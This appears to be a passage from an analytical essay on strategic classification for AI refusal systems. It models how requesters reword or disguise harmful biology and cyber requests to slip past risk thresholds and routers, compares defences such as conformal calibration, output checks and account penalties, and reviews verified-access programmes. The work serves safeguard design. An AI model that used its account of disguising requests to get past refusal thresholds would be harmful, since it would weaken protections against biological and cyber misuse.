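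*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a numerical example. Applicants have scores from 1 to 100, and those with at least 50 are qualified. Raising a score by one point costs a third of the value of acceptance. If the cut-off is 50, unqualified applicants with 48 or 49 raise their scores and get in. If the cut-off is 52, applicants with 50 or 51 still find it worthwhile to raise their scores, but an applicant with 49 doesn't, because the three points needed would cost the full value of acceptance. The decisions are then all correct, but qualified applicants with 50 or 51 bear the cost of raising their scores just to be accepted.

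A developer can shift a refusal threshold in the same way. If rewording that is worth a requester's effort can lower a risk score by up to 0.2, the developer has to lower the ordinary threshold from 0.7 to 0.5. Requesters whose harmless requests score between 0.5 and 0.7 then have to reword them too.

Hardt and colleagues prove that a single shifted cut-off is optimal when costs are separable, which means that

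c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

where x is the original input, y is the altered one, and c₁ and c₂ each give a number to an input. They also give an efficient algorithm for finding a nearly optimal cut-off from labelled examples. But *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that under this assumption, for any two inputs, changing one of them into the other must be free. Text doesn't behave like that. Translating a request from Swahili to English takes effort, and so does translating it back.

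Hardt and colleagues show that, for general cost functions, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also computationally hard to find a local optimum, which is a classifier that no small change improves. A developer therefore can't expect to compute the best possible rule for text, but can still remove the incentive to switch routes.

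#### The limit on the gap

Disguise doesn't pay if

l ≤ s + c/V.

The gap between the two pass rates can't exceed the cost of switching routes divided by V, no matter how much harmless users would benefit from a more lenient ordinary threshold.

One pair of pass rates from the earlier calibration, s = 0.5% and l = 5.5%, keeps the biology miss rate at 1% when 10% of requests are misrouted by accident. The two rates differ by five percentage points, so if the burden of disguising a request is at least 5% of V, nobody gains from it and the miss rate stays at 1%. If the burden is only 2% of V, every requester who can disguise a request has reason to do so, and the miss rate for those who mislead the router is 5.5%.

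Braverman and Garg prove a general version for inputs described by a single number. They measure efficiency as accuracy minus the cost to qualified people of changing their inputs. Under the most efficient rule, the probability of acceptance rises gradually enough that nobody gains by changing their input. The theorem assumes that moving to a less qualified input is free and that changing an input in steps never costs less than changing it directly.

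The same reasoning applies to refusals. If a rule leads some people to reword their requests, we can replace it with one that answers each original request at the pass rate its sender would have reached by rewording, minus the effort of rewording as a share of V. Harmless users get answers less often but no longer spend effort rewording, so they are as well off as before. Harmful requests get fewer answers. Nobody gains by rewording under the new rule, because rewording in two steps can't take less effort than rewording directly.

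A developer may find it hard to keep to such a rule. Once requesters stop disguising their requests, the logs show no disguised requests, and a more lenient ordinary threshold seems to have no downside. If the developer raises the threshold, requesters have a reason to disguise their requests again. Braverman and Garg prove that developers face this temptation whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed one.

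### Harmless users reword too

Switching from the strict route to the lenient one raises a harmless user's chance of getting an answer from 70% to 99%. A student who gets a refusal will probably rephrase the question without meaning to defeat a safeguard.

This rewording changes the data the developer uses to train and audit the router. Suppose 49 students reword a biology question for every person who disguises a harmful one. Then 98% of the reworded biology requests on the ordinary route are harmless. If the developer retrains the router to recognise reworded requests, the students face the strict threshold again and try other wordings. Calibration examples collected before requesters changed their wording no longer resemble live requests, so the thresholds themselves cause the exchangeability assumption to fail.

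*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds that when an institution sets its rule first, the rule that is best for it places a high burden on the people it classifies. Some groups can also adapt more easily than others. In a refusal system, a fluent writer with time to experiment might get past a false refusal that stops someone writing in a second language. A count of refusals would not measure the effort of users who eventually got an answer.

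### Calibrating against rewording

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, build the requester's response into calibration. For a refusal threshold, their method works like this:

1. Choose the set of rewordings to defend against, before computing the threshold. A language model could generate them.
2. For each harmful biology request in the calibration set, compute the risk score of the original and of every allowed rewording. Keep the lowest.
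3. Compute the threshold from these lowest scores with the usual conformal recipe.

With probability at least 1 − α, every allowed version of a new harmful biology request scores at or above the threshold. The guarantee therefore holds even if someone tries all the allowed rewordings and picks the best. The ranking argument still works because the calibration requests and the new one are all treated the same way. The rewordings may depend on the risk classifier, but not on the threshold computed from them.

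Csillag and colleagues tested the general form of the method, which returns a set of plausible labels, with a target of 90% coverage. When simulated spammers altered their emails, ordinary conformal prediction included the correct label 15% of the time, and the strategic version included it 91% of the time. But the sets grew by an average of 1.06 labels in a problem with only two, so many probably listed both "spam" and "not spam". Retraining the spam classifier on altered emails reduced the growth to 0.38 labels. In a refusal system, larger sets correspond to a stricter threshold and more false refusals.

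The guarantee also depends on choosing the right set of rewordings. If people use others, coverage can fall by as much as the average total variation distance between what they do and the closest behaviour in the set. That distance can be 1 even when the wording differs only slightly, and the bound then guarantees no coverage. In the experiments, the method worked when people made less effort than the calibration assumed. It generally failed when they made more, unless the calibration had already assumed a lot of effort.

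#### When rewording changes the group

Csillag and colleagues also give a version with a separate threshold for each group. The guarantee applies to the original input's group, and the proof uses that group's threshold even after the input changes. This is valid if people can't change their group or if no allowed alteration changes it. But a router chooses the threshold from the reworded text, so the proof doesn't cover a rewording that changes the route.

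Suppose no allowed rewording of any harmful biology request scores below 0.4. A biology threshold of 0.4 would then catch every such request on the biology route. But if the router sends a rewording that scores 0.4 to the ordinary route, where the threshold is 0.7, the system answers it. The guarantee for the biology threshold is correct, but the system never applied that threshold to this request.

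The developer can fix this by calibrating the router against rewording as well. The developer sets the router's cut-off so that at most a share ε of harmful biology requests have an allowed rewording that escapes the biology route, and calibrates the biology threshold to α in the same way. As in bound (1), the two shares add up, so the miss rate is at most α + ε, even for someone who tries every allowed rewording.

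With both shares at 0.5%, the 1% guarantee holds for the allowed rewordings, but the router has to recognise 99.5% of harmful biology requests in every allowed version. That would probably cause even more false refusals than the same target for unaltered requests.

### Comparing the defences

The developer can also make disguise less rewarding by lowering the pass rates, or harder by raising c. These options burden harmless users in different ways.

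| Defence | Effect on the incentive | Cost to harmless users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller gap between thresholds | Lowers l | More refusals on the ordinary route |
| Output check on every route | Lowers l and s | Blocked answers and delays |
| Judging the whole conversation | Limits the benefit of rewording within it | One false alarm can end a long conversation |
| Limit on retries | Lowers the total chance of success on both routes | Locks out people whose harmless requests keep failing |
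| Randomised thresholds | Lowers l on average | Identical requests get different results |
| Penalties for accounts | Raises c | Wrongful restrictions and bans |

#### Lowering the pass rates

Narrowing the gap between the two thresholds is the most direct defence, but it removes part of the benefit of having two. If both routes used the strict threshold, the system would refuse 3,000 of every 10,000 harmless ordinary requests, compared with 158 now. Intermediate thresholds would lead to refusal counts between these two.

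A check on the answer can apply the same standard whichever route the request took. The answer is also harder to disguise than the question, because it must still contain something useful. If the check catches a share d of harmful biology answers on both routes, the gap shrinks from 29 points to 29 × (1 − d). To reduce the gap to five points, the check would have to catch about 83% of those answers. OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught a slightly higher share of the harmful responses in its hard test set. If an output check wrongly blocked 1% of harmless answers, it would add about 98 false refusals per 10,000 harmless ordinary requests.

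If a 1% guarantee covers the whole conversation, as Conf-Guard's does, a requester who tries five times in one conversation doesn't get five separate 1% chances. The requester can still get another chance by starting a new conversation. Tracking requests by account closes that gap. It can also connect requests that look harmless separately but are harmful together, a risk that OpenAI lists as under-studied.

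A limit on retries works only if it counts attempts by the same person across conversations. It can also penalize users whose harmless requests are refused by chance. If the strict threshold refused harmless requests independently 30% of the time, 2.7% of users who sent three such requests under it would be refused all three times. The figure would be higher for a biologist, whose requests resemble one another and tend to trigger the same false alarms.

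Putting a detector in front of the router can also make disguise fail more often. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose one that wrongly flags fewer than 2.5% of normal requests on average, or fewer than 250 in 10,000. If 250 were sent to the strict route instead of being refused outright, about 75 would be falsely refused. Their tests used known ways of steering a router, so the detector may do worse against new ones.

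#### Hiding or randomising the threshold

Secrecy makes it harder to plan a disguise, but Hardt and colleagues warn that it "is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn from the classifier's decisions. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study a developer who publishes only a range for the threshold. They prove that this has the same effect as a limited increase in the cost of manipulation. They also show that, for a fixed rule, widening the range never reduces the effort legitimate users need to be sure of acceptance.

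The result assumes cautious users who change their input only if it will pass every threshold in the range. That may describe a loan applicant, but someone who can retry without penalty has no reason to be so cautious. The benefit against misuse is therefore probably smaller.

Randomisation doesn't require secrecy. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025), the developer publishes several classifiers and randomly picks one for each decision. The best mixture can't do worse than the best fixed classifier, since always choosing the same classifier is one possible mixture. In a simple example, people could get past either of two classifiers but not both, and mixing them lowered the error rate from 61% to 50%. Hiding a fixed classifier could work even better against people acting alone, but that advantage disappeared once they pooled a few observations.

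In the running example, the developer could apply the strict threshold to a random share of the requests on the ordinary route. Lowering l from 30% to 6% would require a share of 83%, and the system would then refuse about 2,510 of every 10,000 harmless ordinary requests. Lowering the ordinary threshold for everyone should refuse fewer harmless requests, because it refuses the requests with the highest risk scores instead of choosing at random. Randomisation also makes retries easier, because the system chooses the threshold again each time someone sends the same text. At a pass rate of 6%, at least one of five independent tries succeeds 27% of the time.

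#### Raising the cost with account penalties

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add the risk of getting caught to the cost of manipulation. If the system detects a disguise with probability p and the requester then loses L, the condition for deterrence becomes

V(l − s) ≤ c + pL.

With the original thresholds and c at 5% of V, the expected loss from detection, pL, must be at least 24% of V, the value of an answer. If an account is worth twice as much to the requester as an answer, a 12% chance of detection is enough. If the requester can replace the account for a tenth of the value of an answer, even certain detection is not enough.

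Deterring a requester who has several lenient routes means making all of them unprofitable. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that deciding which routes to check under a fixed inspection budget is NP-hard when people have different but overlapping sets of routes. In one version of their model, the best uniform level of checking deters only the people who would lose most if caught. That may be sensible for inflated loan applications, but it is hard to accept in a biology safeguard, because it leaves the people with the least to lose undeterred.

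Checks also flag harmless users. If the system wrongly flags them a twentieth as often as it detects disguises, a 12% detection rate means 60 wrongful flags per 10,000 harmless users. If all requesters face the same incentives, doubling detection doubles that number without deterring anyone else. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best level of checking is the lowest one that deters. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare detection and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more detection and milder penalties.

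OpenAI uses warnings, restrictions and bans, and calls account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained". Legitimate security work often triggers its monitor, so it combines enforcement with identity checks for people who need regular access. It acknowledges that banned users may return under new identities, which would reduce L to the price of another account.

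## Replacing the predicted group with a verified one

Rewording works because the router's decision depends on text that the requester controls. A developer can instead tie the lenient threshold to the requester's account, which stays the same however the request is worded. People prove that they do security or biology work, the developer marks their accounts, and the system checks for the mark when it chooses a threshold for that subject.

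The text of a request may also not show which group the user belongs to. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix them or an attacker who wants to exploit them.

### What a false claim costs

In the running example, the lenient threshold is worth seeking only if the cost, c, is less than 29% of V, the value of an answer. Suppose for now that every biology request from an unverified account faces the strict threshold, and that getting a verified account under false pretences costs 40% of V. That is more than 29%, so fraud is not worthwhile for a single request.

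But the account works more than once. Someone who wants several different answers, each worth V, gains 0.29V on average per request, so the account pays for itself by the second. If each harmful request leads to the loss of the account with probability d, the account lasts 1/d requests on average, and fraud doesn't pay if

V(l − s) / d ≤ c.

If c is 40% of V, d must be at least 72.5%, which is hard for any monitoring system to achieve. If stricter checks raise c to three times V, a d of about 10% is enough.

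With a verified group, the misrouting rate becomes the share of harmful requests that come from fraudulent, stolen or misused accounts. If two of the 100 harmful biology requests come from such accounts and the other 98 face the strict threshold, the miss rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%, the same as with a router that catches 98%. If the strict threshold let through only 0.5%, the miss rate would stay within 1% as long as that share was at most about 1.7%.

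This share is harder to audit than a router's errors. A reviewer can tell from a request whether it is about biology, but rarely whether somebody stole the account.

### Access for cybersecurity work

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and now runs it as part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), OpenAI added the Blue and Red tiers on August 10. Anthropic's counterpart had a single level of access until October, when Anthropic introduced the three tiers described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

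| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, validating vulnerabilities |
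| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

According to OpenAI, an individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. The key makes the account much harder to steal, but it doesn't show that the applicant is honest.

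Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their registration details. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also attest that it has controls such as background checks and company-controlled devices, and supply evidence of its work. An established testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence, such as a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government.

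At OpenAI, approval takes effect only when Daybreak is switched on for the request. With Blue, OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but keeps the standard safeguards on its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. Reduced refusals on Astra require Red, which also gives access to a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The stronger GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* rates as Critical for cybersecurity, needs a further approval. OpenAI asks for more proof before relaxing safeguards on models that could give an attacker more help. Anthropic adjusts the cybersecurity safeguards on recent Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models according to the tier.

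Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with stated malicious intent. OpenAI prohibits work on systems that the user isn't authorized to test, and it still refuses some requests with Red.

Neither company lets an approved customer pass access on freely. A verified firm that forwarded strangers' prompts would extend its threshold to all of them. OpenAI excludes customer-facing use from Daybreak and refers firms that want it to a partner programme. Anthropic can approve a service in which the firm's own staff operate the model, or a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or read its raw output.

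### Access for biology

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organisations, not individuals. Applicants must show who they are, that they have authority to apply, and that the research fits their institution's mission. In the terms, the customer confirms that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. Approval covers OpenAI's mainline models, and only for the uses described in the application. The company has a separate route to its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

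Anthropic's August update to Fable 5 left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and the company promised to fix this through trusted access. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic calls "more permissive for biology-related work", but Fable is not among the models listed. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards, so a verified penetration tester faces the same ones as anyone else.

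### How people lose access

OpenAI continues to monitor the most capable cyber models after approval. When suspicious activity on its API passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can temporarily revoke access. If the customer labels each end user's traffic with an identifier, OpenAI can suspend an individual user after warnings and human review. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. Customers can appeal to have access restored before a seven-day period ends.

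Individuals can also lose Daybreak Blue by removing their hardware key or turning off the required account security, and must then verify their identity again. OpenAI can suspend access in its biology programme at its sole discretion, and the customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation that exceeds its seat limit on Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

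Verification can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. It doesn't say how many accounts were affected or what the fault was. One fault in a verification process can put many accounts in the wrong group at once, whereas a router's mistakes are mostly spread over individual requests.

The two companies' programme pages give no counts of approved users, wrong refusals or abuse by verified accounts. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks. It says high demand is delaying Red Team Access decisions, which suggests there are many applications but doesn't show how many are approved. It also warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work.

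Evidence on abuse is indirect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models except one case of distillation (training another model on a model's outputs). Anthropic picked the most notable cases, and the period ended before the three cybersecurity tiers existed, so the report can't show how well those tiers work.

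### People who can't qualify

The most common complaint about such programmes is that they favour people backed by institutions. Independent researchers can get Blue or Defense Access but can't apply for the higher tiers, and individuals can't apply to OpenAI's biology programme. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for select institutions with service agreements, acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

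A careful researcher can also fail verification because of where they work. Daybreak is not available in every region. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the legal environment among the reasons for turning an organisation down, along with the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A paid plan, a hardware key and a professional certification are harder to afford in a poor country.

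The companies partly address this. Anthropic names bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers among those who can apply for Defense Access, and everyday security work such as reviewing code needs no approval. Through *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI lets nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure apply for subsidised access. Subsidies lower the price but don't help people in regions where the programme doesn't operate.

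### Privacy

Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic's identity checks may involve storing a scan of an ID, a photo or video, and "facial geometry templates", which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. The Cyber Verification Program also requires data retention so that Anthropic can look for misuse. A security researcher's retained conversations may describe unfixed weaknesses.

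Some organisations with an exemption can use the programme without data retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control. Individuals have less choice. OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not change a customer's existing retention settings.

A company that can't distinguish between its users has to apply the strictest rule to all of them. According to Techzine, when the US government barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no immediate way to tell who was foreign and withdrew both models from everyone. This supports offering verification to people who want it, but it doesn't justify keeping their documents longer than the check requires.

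Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's programme to the checks banks run on customers, in which they learn what is normal for each customer and investigate departures from it. This approach is harder to apply to penetration testers because their normal work looks like an attack, so a monitor must use the user's tier as well as their behaviour.

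### Insiders and stolen accounts

A credential is weak evidence of its holder's purpose. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for advanced work that could have aided weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes the company as calling those involved "working scientists" and adding that it did not assert any intent to harm. Many of them might well have passed an employment check. In cybersecurity, Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties from two of the victims.

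Limiting seats reduces this risk. If one approved person in 1,000 would misuse access (an invented figure), the chance that a team includes at least one such person is 2.5% for 25 people, 7.2% for 75, and 63% for 1,000. Defense Access has no default seat limit.

A dishonest employee already has the account, so c is close to zero and only the expected loss from detection, pL, can deter them. Verification raises L, because a person whose real name is on file can't return as cheaply as someone who buys a new account. If L, here the loss of the job and the access, is ten times V, a 2.9% chance of detection is enough to offset the 29-point gain, though it won't deter an employee who no longer cares about the job.

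An attacker who steals a verified user's credentials bypasses the identity check. In one case in Anthropic's report, attackers used a company's stolen API key (the code that lets software use the model) for about three weeks. Defense Access currently accepts only keys that expire within seven days, which would have limited the attackers to a week at most unless they could also steal the replacement key. It will stop accepting even these keys on December 15, 2026. Before these programmes existed, in May 2025, Anthropic was already vetting users by hand before exempting them from its classifiers, and paying outside firms to look for leaked credentials on black markets.

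### What the router still has to do

The example above assumed that every biology request from an unverified account faces the strict threshold. Without a router, the developer can ensure this only by applying the strict threshold to everything those accounts send, which wrongly refuses 3,000 of every 10,000 harmless ordinary requests. Otherwise, the developer needs a router to pick out the biology requests, and someone can still disguise one.

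A requester will use whichever way in costs least. If a disguise costs 5% of V and a false account costs 40%, hardly anyone will use a false account. With the present router, the miss rate is 3.9% for the 98 unverified harmful requests and 30% for the two verified ones. The overall rate is 4.4%, so adding verification without changing anything else has made the system slightly worse.

Verification helps if the developer uses it to make the router stricter. With a cut-off that catches 99% of harmful biology requests, the same calculation gives 0.98 × 1.29% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.9%. The added strictness no longer affects verified biologists, which removes the strongest argument against it. It still affects everyone else, with 970 false refusals per 10,000 harmless ordinary requests.

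Requests from verified users also need a router. Each user's approval covers one subject, so the system has to detect when a security tester starts asking about pathogens, and it has to detect extortion in a tier that permits exploit development. The developer could calibrate a separate threshold for verified accounts, since verification status is always on record. But meeting a 1% target would require at least 99 harmful requests from such accounts, and examples written by staff may look nothing like what a real insider would send.

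Some facts, such as whether the owner of a target agreed to a penetration test, appear in neither the text nor the account. The test's legitimacy depends on that agreement, and even a fully credentialed tester can use the same tools against a company that never hired them. OpenAI tells developers who build agents for this work to check each sensitive action against the approved scope before the agent carries it out, and to block the action if that review is unavailable.
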